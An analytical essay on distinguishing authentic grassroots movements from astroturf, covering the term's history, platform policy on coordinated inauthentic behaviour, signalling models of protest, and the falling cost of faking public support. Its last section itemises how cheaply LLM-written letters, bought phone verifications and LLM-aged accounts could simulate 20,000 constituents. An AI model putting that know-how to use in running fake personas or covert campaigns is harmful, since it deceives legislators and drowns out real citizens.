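# Telling authentic grassroots movements from AI-generated astroturf campaigns

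## What makes a movement grassroots, and what makes one astroturf?

A grassroots movement is collective political action by people who hold the view they express and chose to take part. Astroturfing is the practice of presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous public support while hiding who is behind it. Both reach legislators and newspapers as letters, posts, petitions and crowds. Software that writes fluent text on request has made astroturfing easier and has revived an old debate about how it differs from a grassroots movement.

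Genuine grassroots campaigns and astroturf can look alike, as two American cases show. In August 2012 conservative activists answered the politician Mike Huckabee's call for an "appreciation day" for the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, whose president was being criticised for opposing same-sex marriage. The chain had record sales that day. Around the same time, a group called Students for Academic Choice defended for-profit colleges, which faced hard questions about student debt and low graduation rates. In both cases ordinary people seemed to be defending a business under attack. But the sociologist Edward Walker (2012) explained in *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* that the colleges had created the student group themselves, whereas Huckabee and other conservative leaders, not the company, had coordinated the restaurant event. Because the genuine event had organisers too, planning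 alone doesn't distinguish astroturf from a grassroots movement.

### The word and its definitions

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, named after the Houston stadium that first used it. People usually credit the word's political sense to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, in 1985. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scholarship, repeats a version of the story in which Bentsen was reacting to letters against a tax on alcohol, but leaves open whether it is accurate. Bentsen did make the remark, but he was reacting to mail against proposals to tax fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. According to a Washington Post report of 7 August 1985, reproduced in Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021), the insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail against the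 proposals. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," Bentsen said of the mail he had received. "This is generated mail."

Others had made the pun before him. In 1972 the writer Sam Smith dismissed the suddenly populist Democratic presidential candidates as salesmen "hawking Astroturf", and a Nebraska newspaper made a similar pun in 1976. The verb came later. Barry Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, an entry in an online dictionary of word origins, records "astroturfing" in print by 1993.

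Time's *Peddling Influence* describes 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards from the insurers' campaign that produced Bentsen's generated mail. Quigley (1985), in *Before tax reforms are applauded, let's examine the facts*, a guest column in an Idaho newspaper, told readers that local life insurance agents would gladly give them ready-to-mail postcards. Many of the senders were therefore probably real policyholders with their own money at stake, though they mailed cards someone else had written. This puts the case that made the word "astroturf" famous close to the borderline between astroturf and grassroots.

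Scholars have never agreed on what separates grassroots movements from astroturf. The economists Lyon and Maxwell define astroturf narrowly, as artificial grassroots campaigns created by public relations firms. TobaccoTactics' *Astroturfing*, a reference page on the cigarette industry's lobbying, applies the term when a concealed company or organisation sets the agenda and strategy of what looks like a citizens' group. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* uses a broader definition that includes a letter drafted by a lobbyist and sent to the hometown paper by a willing local resident. Research on online astroturfing has extended the term to fake product reviews, click farms and sock puppets (extra accounts that one person runs under other names). Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles that used the word in their title, abstract or keywords,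 but only 41 had it in the title and dealt solely with the subject. The only point of agreement they found was the intent to make grassroots support look larger than it is.

Walker does not call all corporate-funded mobilisation astroturf. His book *Grassroots for Hire* studies the consultants whom companies pay to mobilise the public, a trade that took shape in the 1970s and that he valued in 2012 at $1 billion a year. Walker (2014), in *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing*, reported that nearly 40% of the Fortune 500 appeared on at least one such consultant's client list. The consultants' services include recruiting letter-writers, ghostwriting blogs, staging seemingly chance encounters with legislators and helping to put on protests. In an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Walker reserved the word "astroturf" for campaigns with at least one of three features: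 heavy incentives to take part, a pretence of mass support that conceals one or a few sponsors, or outright forgery, fraud or misrepresentation. His example is Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group from about 2005 that hid the fact that Wal-Mart was its only funder.

He also told Farrell that the popular picture of grassroots action as spontaneous and without strategy has always been something of a myth. Effective organising needs organisations with money and staff. Consultants mostly copy citizen groups by looking for sympathisers, studying the opposition and working on the framing, but they have better data and richer clients.

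### Four questions inside one word

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "authentic" as one property when it bundles together four:

- Is there a real person behind each voice?
- Does that person hold the view, and did they consent to the message?
- Who wrote the words?
- Can the audience see who organised the campaign and who paid for it?

Alloing and colleagues use a coarser scheme with two axes, whether the public is authentic and whether the sponsor is open or concealed. Their cases show that two axes help but are not quite enough. Friends of Glass looked like a movement of European citizens who prefer glass bottles, but a public relations agency ran it for the glass bottle makers. Its supporters were real and sincere, but its sponsor was hidden. In 2014, Bell Canada got its employees to post glowing reviews of its apps. The reviewers were real people, but they posed as ordinary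 customers, and the company paid a fine. Alloing and colleagues count Bell's public as less than authentic because its members were employees, which treats whether the reviewers were real and whether they were sincere as a single question.

The four questions are most useful when their answers differ. For example, when a union sends its members a form letter to forward to their representative, each sender exists, agrees with the letter and chose to send it, but the union wrote the words, usually with its name on them. Nearly everybody would call this grassroots politics, and they would be right, because the recipient can see that many people signed one text and can weigh it accordingly. Pressure would undermine this. If an employer pressures its staff to send the same letter, the signatures come from real people who haven't freely consented.

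A citizen might ask a chatbot to write her letter about a bus route. The chatbot is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes fluent messages on request. The citizen is a real person who means what the letter says, and nobody organised her. Only the wording isn't hers, and the recipient seems to lose nothing except a hint about how well she writes. Software that looks for AI prose would still flag her letter. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Puppets or partners?* that any rule demanding proof of unaided authorship would discriminate against people who rely on AI for access, including non-native speakers. AI authorship alone is therefore weak evidence of astroturfing.

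A campaign can also be astroturf when it repeats a popular opinion. Suppose that most of a town opposes a new incinerator and that a developer's rival runs two thousand fake accounts saying so. An operator can now hand such accounts to AI agents, LLM-based programs that post and reply over many steps with little supervision, and give each a persona, an invented identity with its own name, history and style. The posts express a view that the town really holds, but the campaign is still astroturf because the personas aren't real people, and a councillor who counts them will overestimate how many residents cared enough to speak.

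The paid text-message drive is harder to classify. A company hires a firm to text a long list of phone numbers, and those who agree with its position tap a link that sends a letter to their senator. The senders are real people who hold the view, but the firm wrote most of the words. Whether the drive is astroturf depends almost entirely on disclosure. Walker advises consultants to find people with an independent interest in the cause and to be open about the client and the money. A drive that follows this advice is organised and paid for, but it deceives nobody. If it hides its client, it is astroturf even if every supporter is sincere. Hiding the client also weakens the supporters' consent, since some of them might have declined had they known who was asking.

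But disclosure doesn't make such a campaign representative. Walker found that consultants target the people most likely to say yes, mostly strong partisans with a record of political activity, who are already over-represented. They also recruit unexpected allies for show. When Intuit, which makes the TurboTax software, was fighting a plan for the tax authority to prepare simple returns, consultants enlisted religious leaders and officials of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. A campaign can pass all four questions, or fail only on who wrote the words, and still poorly represent what the public thinks.

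### A false crowd with true opinions

This is also why astroturfing is distinct from disinformation, although the two often occur together and some scholars use the words interchangeably. Disinformation is false content, whereas an astroturf campaign may state correct facts and express an opinion that many people share. The deception lies in "the *inauthenticity* of the apparent crowd", as Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) write in *When Detection Fails*. They conclude that methods that look for false statements are no use against astroturfing, as there may be none to find. Alloing and colleagues add that a good deal of astroturfing, such as liking a post or registering an account, makes no statement at all. By their account, a politician who spreads a falsehood under his own name is not astroturfing, but a group that poses as a single individual is, even if the message it posts is genuine.

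"Bot" and "fake" also mean different things. A bot is an account that software runs, and a fake is an account that misrepresents who is speaking. Troll farm accounts, run by paid staff who pose as invented people, are fake but not automated, while an account that openly posts flood warnings from a river gauge is automated but not fake. Many accounts mix human and automated activity. Kunst and colleagues cite an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users which found that accounts that switched between bot-like and human behaviour typically belonged to real activists and public figures who automated some of their posting. Anyone who treats all automation as deception will misclassify those people.

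### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Platforms needed a rule they could enforce without judging opinions, and Facebook's spread furthest. In 2018 its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about "who they are or what they're doing". *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reported that the company had taken down more than 50 such networks in twelve months. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) described deception that fell short of the coordinated kind, and acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct.

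The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy (Meta is Facebook's parent company) shows how the definition then changed. An early version covered any accounts, pages or groups "working in concert" to mislead people, including about how popular something was, as long as fake accounts were central. A later version covered only "particularly sophisticated" operations whose operators used adversarial methods, pursued strategic objectives and sought above all to manipulate public debate. The current version drops the condition about public debate, which makes it broader, but false identities must still be central, and the operators must still use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The general ban on inauthentic behaviour has also narrowed. It no longer lists deceiving users about the popularity of content, which is close to a definition of astroturfing. Meta's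 *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour as networks that work together to mislead people using false identities, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic.

Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that Facebook's narrower definition of a violation lets activity that once broke the rules stay on the platform. When they searched Facebook for coordination, they found some influence operations, but mostly media groups pushing their own stories, activists sharing memes, gambling and scam advertisers, and hijacked public groups. According to the notes in Snurb.info's *Towards a New Typology for 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour'* (2024), Rogers gave the example in a conference talk of the Daily Wire, an American right-wing publisher whose many pages all promote the same material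 and remain up because nothing about them looks adversarial.

Meta's choice has some merit, because a rule against coordination as such would catch unions, churches and most serious campaigns. But it leaves the rule covering only identity, the first of the four questions, and doing little about a hidden sponsor who works through real people. Some researchers prefer a term without that limit. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to raise the visibility of content and deceive audiences, without requiring that anyone's identity be false.

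### Real people, central script

Kunst and colleagues think campaigns are moving into this gap. They sort online influence by whether the identity behind an account is real and whether a person or a central system writes the message.

| | Real identity | Invented identity |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the message | Grassroots action | Troll farm |
| A central system generates the message | Cyborg propaganda | Botnet |

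"Cyborg propaganda" is a name for a case that earlier classifications left out, in which real, verified people post messages that a central system wrote for them with AI. An organiser issues a directive, say to oppose a tax bill. A language model uses the directive and each supporter's posting history and background to write each of them a different message, in something like their own voice. Supporters approve their messages with a tap or two, in apps that companies already sell for this purpose. The system then tracks reactions and adjusts the next directive.

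The grid is useful, but it has no axis for concealment. Bentsen's postcards also paired real senders with a central text, as does the union's form letter. Kunst and colleagues argue that AI campaigns differ because older ones had to choose between volume and stealth. A template sent a million times is easy to recognize, whereas AI can vary every copy and so hide the central source. They come close to conceding the importance of concealment when they locate the core moral problem in the hidden organizer who disguises one campaign as many independent voices, rather than in the use of AI to write.

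On the darker of their two readings of the practice, participants become "cognitive proxies", human relays whose job is to get a message past the filters. Participants still consent, but they now approve messages instead of writing them. This also harms other people, because a crowd's opinion is informative only if its members judge more or less independently. When thousands of people spread one seed narrative, onlookers can come to believe it is the majority view and may then join in.

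On the other reading, the participants know what they are doing. A few residents fighting a corporate project get little attention when they post separately, while the company can buy advertising. Pooling their accounts gives them collective influence, as a union does for workers. People who have a firm opinion but struggle to write get a decent paragraph, which they can edit before it is posted. Under an authoritarian government, a thousand simultaneous posts may protect dissidents whom the state would otherwise target individually, though the regime could use the same tool to stage displays of loyalty.

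Kunst and colleagues argue that the hopeful reading holds only if four conditions are met: poorly funded groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones; participants can see who issued the directive, who paid for it and why; participants can alter the text substantially; and the operator is identifiable and subject to the disclosure rules that bind other political spenders. They judge that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions. That judgement rests partly on vendors' marketing, which they treat as evidence of what the products are supposed to do, not of how campaigns have used them. Only usage data could show how often supporters rewrite a draft before posting it. The point about hidden directives is stronger, because much of the effect of personalised wording is to hide that the messages are centrally directed. A tool governed by its own participants, with its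 funding and instructions public, would meet all four conditions, and Kunst and colleagues accept that someone could build one.

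## Why did letters, posts and crowds ever count as evidence of public opinion?

Legislators cannot observe public opinion directly. Constituents say nothing about most bills, and those who write or march are never a random sample. Economists and political scientists have treated political action as a signal to explain why officials can still learn from it. A signal carries information because it takes time, effort or money, and people with a strong reason to act are more willing to spend these than people without one.

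### Who turns out, and what a leader can infer

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) develops this idea for mass protest. In the model, a leader must decide whether to change a policy, and citizens have private information relevant to the decision. For example, a citizen might know that a new clinic fee has kept her neighbours away. Taking action requires each citizen to spend time or money or accept some risk, while a better policy benefits everybody, so each is tempted to stay at home and let the others march.

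Who marches depends on how strongly people lean. Extremists want one policy whatever the facts turn out to be. Some of them march regardless of what they know, to push the leader their way, and others stay at home in the hope that an uninformed leader will choose what they like. Many moderates are so close to indifferent that marching isn't worth the effort. Others, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, care enough to make the effort but decide whether to march based on what they know, so only their turnout carries information.

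The leader can't pick extremists out of a crowd, but can estimate how many would have come anyway and subtract them. Suppose the leader expects 8,000 committed opponents of a new road to march against it regardless, and will drop the road if more than 5,000 others join them. A march of 10,000 includes only 2,000 others, so the leader keeps the road, but a march of 15,000 includes 7,000, so the leader drops it. The leader discounts the 8,000, however sincere they are, because they would have marched whatever the road's effects.

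Astroturf works because hired or invented supporters pose as people with no prior stake, so the leader doesn't know to subtract them from the total. That is presumably why the consultants Walker studied value unexpected allies.

A self-interested person may join a crowd because her participation could decide the outcome. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) gives an example in which ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them, and each would suffer a personal loss from revolting of between 0 and 1. A person's effort matters only if exactly two of the other nine take part. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone), everyone whose loss would be below about 0.28 revolts, and each person's chance of being decisive is also about 0.28. In another, nobody revolts, since a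 lone rebel achieves nothing. The same people with the same grievances can therefore revolt or stay silent. An empty square is weak evidence that people are content, even though the policymaker in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) learns something from abstentions as well as from actions.

Lohmann concedes that crowds of hundreds of thousands are a challenge for this kind of theory, since no single marcher is likely to be decisive. Leipzig had such crowds in 1989. Its citizens marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, even though East Germany had violently suppressed a mass revolt in 1953. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, days before the Berlin Wall fell. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* interprets 42 Monday demonstrations there between 1989 and 1991 as a process that brought hidden information about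 the regime into public view. On this account, a crowd matters to the extent that it reveals something new. *Unsurprising Protests?* (Johansen 2025) accordingly argues that autocratic regimes with seemingly democratic institutions can wait out larger protests, because they have already learned from those institutions how strong the opposition is.

### What a hidden subsidy does to the signal

In 2004 the economists Lyon and Maxwell modeled what happens when a firm can secretly pay for an interest group's lobbying. In their model, an official sets the strictness of a rule and wants it to match the harm a project does, which is equally likely to be low or high. The official doesn't know which, but the group does. The group always wants a laxer rule than the official would choose. The firm wants the laxest rule it can get whatever the harm, so the official learns nothing from the firm's own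 lobbying.

An example shows how the cost of lobbying makes a group believable. Suppose harm is either 0 (low) or 1 (high), the official wants a rule equal to the harm, and the group wants a rule 1 below that. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual rule and the one it wants. When the harm is low, getting a rule of 0 instead of 1 cuts the group's loss from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. When the harm is high, the same change cuts it from 1 to 0, a gain of 1. If lobbying is free, the group lobbies in both cases, and an official who understands this ignores the lobbying and sets a middling rule of 0.5. If lobbying costs 1.5, the group lobbies only when the harm is low, so the official can set the right rule every time. In general, the cost must lie between a(2d − a) and a(2d + a), where a is the gap between low and high harm and d is the distance between the group's ideal rule and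 the official's. The group always lobbies if the cost is below this range and never lobbies if it is above.

If the firm secretly covers enough of the group's costs when the harm is high, the group will lobby whether the harm is high or low. In the example, a payment of 0.75, half the cost of lobbying, is enough because the group likes the laxer rule for its own reasons. The official knows that firms do this and goes back to 0.5. When the harm really is low, the group still spends its own 1.5 on lobbying but gets 0.5 instead of the 0 it would have got before. The sincere group loses its credibility even though nobody paid it, because the official knows it could have been paid.

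Officials can deter astroturf by auditing some lobbyists, but deterrence costs more as the group's bias grows, because a strongly biased group needs only a small payment to lobby. Lyon and Maxwell prove that the official would be better off if the law made firms disclose what they spend on astroturf. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 contained such a requirement, but it didn't survive committee. It might have exposed campaigns like People for the West!, which called itself grassroots but drew 96% of its 1992 funding from corporate sponsors, including mining companies with an interest in keeping a law that let them acquire public land at $5 an acre.

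Disclosure wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a firm can also openly make a group's lobbying uninformative. In what Lyon and Maxwell call a "bear hug," the firm publicly pays a group, even a hostile one, either to lobby in every case or never to lobby. The official can then no longer infer anything from whether the group speaks up.

Crowds and petitions are noisier than a single interest group. In *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) model turnout as ordinary citizens plus a random number of activists who turn up whatever the facts. They measure how much turnout reveals by taking the difference between expected turnout when a policy change is warranted and when it isn't, then dividing it by the typical variation in the number of activists. Suppose 12,000 people would come if the change were warranted and 10,000 if it weren't. If the number of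 activists varies by about 500, the leader can tell from the turnout whether the change is warranted, but if it varies by 4,000, the leader learns little. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention astroturfing as one source of this noise, along with senators' worry about "bot-calling" when they weigh the calls their offices receive.

Their most worrying result is that turnout can abruptly stop being informative. As noise grows, citizens come to expect that the leader will ignore the turnout, so those who would have acted on what they knew stop doing so, which makes the turnout even less informative. Past a certain level of noise, the only equilibrium is one in which turnout carries no information. A fake campaign could therefore do damage by adding enough noise, without persuading anybody. The result is a theorem about a stylised crowd, though, and nobody has measured how close any real legislature is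 to the threshold.

Ekmekci and Lauermann find that even nearly effortless participation can convey everything citizens know when they are well informed and the leader's preferences are close to theirs. Making participation harder helps when the leader starts out at odds with the public. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, showed that if each citizen's information is too poor relative to the leader's bias, a protest of any size conveys nothing.

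### Putting numbers on a flood of letters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show the effect of cheap faking. It multiplies the prior odds that support is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if support is real than if it is manufactured. The result is the odds that support is real after the observation.

Suppose an official thinks that real concern and a manufactured campaign are equally likely, and then receives a flood of letters. Real concern produces such a flood half the time, but a manufactured campaign does so only 5% of the time, because faking on that scale is hard. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so even odds become 10 to 1, and the official can be 91% sure that the concern is real. If faking gets easier and a manufactured campaign succeeds 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and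 the official can be only 56% sure, even if the letters are word for word the same.

Easier faking probably does more harm than this, because it also tempts more people to try. If manufactured campaigns become twice as common as real concern, the same flood of letters leaves the official only 38% sure that the concern is real. But the calculation assumes that a campaign is either manufactured or sincere, when it can be both. Many senders of Bentsen's "generated mail" probably did care about their insurance policies.

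A further problem is that the letters may not be independent. Treat each letter as a noisy reading of what the public thinks, and let r be the average correlation between the errors in any two letters, so that r is 0 for fully independent letters and 1 for copies of a single one. The average of n letters is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent letters. This is the effective number of voices. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview several people from the same street. The reasoning is that independent errors cancel out as letters pile up, while shared errors don't.

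With 20,000 letters and r = 0.01, the denominator is about 201, so the letters provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by reading the mail. Sending more letters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. The first 2,000 letters already provide as much evidence as about 95 independent ones.

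The formula assumes that all the letters are equally noisy, that the official wants to know the average opinion, and that the errors don't all lean the same way. The last assumption is the least realistic. People who write in are usually those who care most, and 20,000 independent letters from the angriest 20,000 residents would still mislead the official. Someone also has to estimate r, since it can't be observed directly. And the formula measures information about opinion, not the number of people who sent letters. A union's form letter may contain only one argument, but if 20,000 members chose to send it, it has the support of 20,000 voters.

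People who discuss an issue before writing letters or protesting will sound alike, but they may also each know more as a result. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini ran experiments in a laboratory and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that sharing information within groups changed who protested and led to better policy choices when citizens and the policymaker were in conflict. So an official who discounts every similar-sounding group will sometimes throw away good information.

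### The four traditional cues

Officials judged their mail by rules of thumb about a campaign's cost, organisation, wording and range of participants, and few ever calculated a likelihood ratio. These rules were useful because real movements produced the right signs naturally, while anyone faking a movement had to buy them.

Cost did the most to keep that 5% low. The insurers' campaign that Bentsen mocked cost about $3 per piece of mail, or millions of dollars in all. Spending on that scale ruled out pranksters, small pressure groups and companies with only a modest sum at stake, but not the insurance industry. A flood of mail therefore showed that somebody cared a great deal, but not whether that was a large number of citizens or one rich sponsor.

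A campaign's organisation helped show whether it was real, because a large fake needed hired writers, phone operators and printers. Any of them might talk to a reporter, and the payments left records. Real movements have organisers too, but they also tend to have local branches, a history of meetings and members whose neighbours can vouch for them. A reporter who found these could usually rule out that a sponsor had assembled the movement the month before. These signs failed when a sponsor could work through an existing organisation. Lyon and Maxwell describe a public relations firm, funded by the drug industry's trade association, that solicited signatures on the letterhead of a nonprofit called the Consumer Alliance.

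The language of a letter showed whether its writer had taken trouble over it. A constituent who wrote in her own words had spent part of an evening on the letter, and she usually mentioned things an outsider wouldn't know, such as which bus no longer stopped outside the hospital. A handful of hired authors could not have written thousands of distinct, locally accurate letters before a vote. Such letters couldn't show that the writers' opinions were typical, and judging letters by their language was always unfair to sincere people who write badly or would rather sign something already written.

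Heterogeneity is a property of the whole pile of mail. A real public gives different reasons, writes on different days and makes different mistakes. An official who noticed this was judging by eye that r was low. The cue ruled out a single central source working with little labor, because someone had to create each difference by hand. One public relations firm did that. Lyon and Maxwell quote Davies, of Davies Communications, describing how his staff telephoned people and offered to write their letters for them. The staff then copied the letters by hand, on "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an elderly woman, and used different stamps and envelopes. Businesses got their letters on their own letterhead.

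Such a pile of letters would have looked varied, and in a sense it was, since each sender had agreed to their letter over the phone. But the firm had to call every sender and write a letter for each. The organisation, language and heterogeneity cues therefore also depended on cost. They worked as long as staff, prose and variety were expensive, and generative AI has changed the price of all three.

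### How officials weigh what reaches them

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that power-holders respond to protesters who display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, meaning that they behave respectably, agree on what they want, turn out in large numbers and look likely to come back. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested this in *Demonstrating Power* with 269 Belgian politicians, including members of parliament, ministers and party leaders. Each politician watched two fictional television reports, each about a minute long, of a Brussels demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum policy. The demand stayed the same, but the researchers varied how the protest looked. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the issue interested them, how far they agreed with the protesters and whether they would act.

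| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Effect on interest | Effect on agreement | Effect on intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop window, arrests | Calm march | Not significant | +0.38 | Not significant |
| Unity | Some marchers wanted peace in Syria instead | One clear message | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
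| Commitment | No further action planned | Second march in a row, another planned | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

These effects are modest. A protest strong on all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one weak on all four. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave estimate that the politician most favourable to asylum seekers would score the protest 8.59 for agreement, and the least favourable 2.39. But politicians of the left and the right responded to the features in much the same way, and it is striking that one minute of television moved them at all. The experiment covered one issue in one country, and it recorded what politicians said they would do after watching a report they knew to be invented.

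The politicians rewarded unity, even though it is the quality a central organiser can supply most easily. Wouters and Walgrave also varied a fifth feature, the diversity of the marchers, by showing either only Afghan and African asylum seekers or a wide mix of associations and Belgian sympathisers. This had no significant effect. Diversity among marchers isn't the same as variety in letters, but the result gives little reason to think that legislators treat variety as a cue without prompting. Tilly himself regarded the four qualities as a performance, more about appearance than reality.

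Madestam et al. (2013), in *Do political protests matter?*, studied the rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, and found that members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. They also found that each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote. They conclude that protests build movements by changing people's views as well as revealing existing ones. If that is right, a convincing fake movement might create some of the support it simulates, though the study concerned real crowds.

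In US federal rulemaking, by contrast, comments matter for their substance and are not counted as votes. The Administrative Procedure Act, as Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*, generally requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule, take public comments and publish a final rule that responds to all the significant ones. Ten thousand copies of one argument therefore give the agency no more to answer than a single copy does. In theory, this makes the process harder to swamp than a legislator's inbox.

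Agencies' behaviour seems broadly consistent with that. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) analysed 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, using a language model to match comments to the individual obligations in each proposed rule. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, however, the link was too uncertain to rely on, and most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Nor did it clearly matter which side commenters took, although an agency that treated comments as votes should have revised opposed obligations more often. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations that drew at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

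Fan and Yao provide less evidence about mass campaigns, because rulemakings that attract a lot of attention also attract many form letters and attachment-only submissions. Only about a third of the comments in their 36 rulemakings were suitable for analysis. Earlier research that they review suggests that the commenter's identity matters more than the number of comments. One study found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not.

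## How much cheaper has AI made a fake movement?

Suppose a sponsor wants a state legislature to receive 20,000 letters against a bill, each about 200 words long and no two alike. Before language models, people had to write them. If each letter takes 15 minutes, including the time to find a plausible local detail, the job takes 5,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 125 people. At $20 an hour, wages come to $100,000, not counting an office or a manager.

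Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so a 200-word letter is about 270 tokens. If the operator also sends 500 tokens of instructions with each request, describing the bill, the supposed writer and the tone, the whole job takes 10 million tokens of input and 5.4 million of output. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which providers bill as output, and the last column below allows 1,000 tokens of it per letter. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the other two prices.

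| Writer | Rate | 20,000 letters | With hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $20 an hour | $100,000 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens in, $0.50 out | $3.70 | $13.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 in, $10 out | $74 | $274 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 in, $40 out | $296 | $1,096 |

The price list that OpenAI publishes halves Luna's rates for batch jobs, which would suit letters that nobody needs at once.

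The estimate for human writers is the less certain one. Fast writers in a low-wage country, at 5 minutes a letter and $5 an hour, would cost about $8,300, still more than 2,000 times Luna's price without reasoning. Checking the letters now costs more than writing them. Paying someone $20 an hour to read one letter in fifty, at a minute each, would cost $133.

These numbers overstate the change in one respect, because a sponsor who wanted only volume never needed 125 writers. One author could write a form letter. The $100,000 bought variety, which AI has made almost free.

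### Accounts, names and an audience

To appear on social media as 20,000 people, the sponsor needs accounts, and most platforms open one only after texting a code to a working phone number. Grey-market suppliers sell these codes, running "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers and charging for each verification. A University of Cambridge announcement from December 2025, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, introduced an index that tracks these prices daily. The accompanying paper in Science, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost on average $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem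 Post reported.

The codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms now recognise and block many virtual ones. If suppliers charge for failed codes, verifying 20,000 accounts at the average American price would cost about $5,800 with a 90% success rate and about $24,800 with a 21% rate. Even the lower figure is about 1,500 times Luna's price for the letters.

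Adding the two costs together gives a fairer idea of the fall in price. A campaign with human writers and the better accounts would have cost about $106,000. With Luna and a proofreader, it costs about $5,900, roughly one-eighteenth as much. The writing alone became about 27,000 times cheaper.

AI has done little to the price of a phone number, which depends on hardware and law. The Cambridge team attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. At the Japanese price, 20,000 verifications cost $98,600, about the same as the human writers. A government could therefore restore much of the cost barrier that language models removed, but only on platforms where a number's country of origin matters. WhatsApp and Telegram show users each other's numbers, so a campaign there needs local ones. Verifications for the two averaged $1.02 and $0.89 worldwide,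 and these prices rose by 15% and 12% respectively in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The researchers suspect that influence operations increased demand, though the price data don't identify the buyers. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where most users wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

Fake engagement was already cheap before language models became good. The *Methodology* page of COTSI, the Cambridge index, cites a 2022/2023 study by a NATO-affiliated research centre in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, 20,000 comments would cost €1,000.

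An account also needs a history, because one that opened last week and posts only about a bill looks suspicious. Some small vendors "farm" accounts by hand to build that history, but an operator can also do it with a language model. If each of the 20,000 accounts posts once a day for 90 days, with 500 input tokens and 70 output tokens per post, using Luna costs about $153. The process still takes 90 days, so the operator must either start before the bill is news or buy accounts that somebody else has already aged.

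Letters to a legislator don't require accounts, but they do require names and addresses in the right district. An operator who takes these from a list risks having a staffer call a constituent who never wrote. Recruiting real supporters is safer, but AI saves much less there. OpenAI lists a voice model at $0.05 a minute, plus charges for the text model behind it, while a human caller paid $20 an hour costs about $0.33 a minute. If calls average two minutes and one in twenty produces a letter, 20,000 letters take 800,000 minutes of conversation, which would cost about $267,000 with human callers and at least $40,000 with the voice model. The assumed response rate may be far off, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the two costs, which is less than seven to one.

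Attention is the hardest thing for a fake movement to buy, and purchased views only raise the view count. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the best-known covert operation of the 2016 US election, had paid staff and plenty of posts. Yet 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper text would have let the agency post more, but it isn't obvious that more people would have read the posts.

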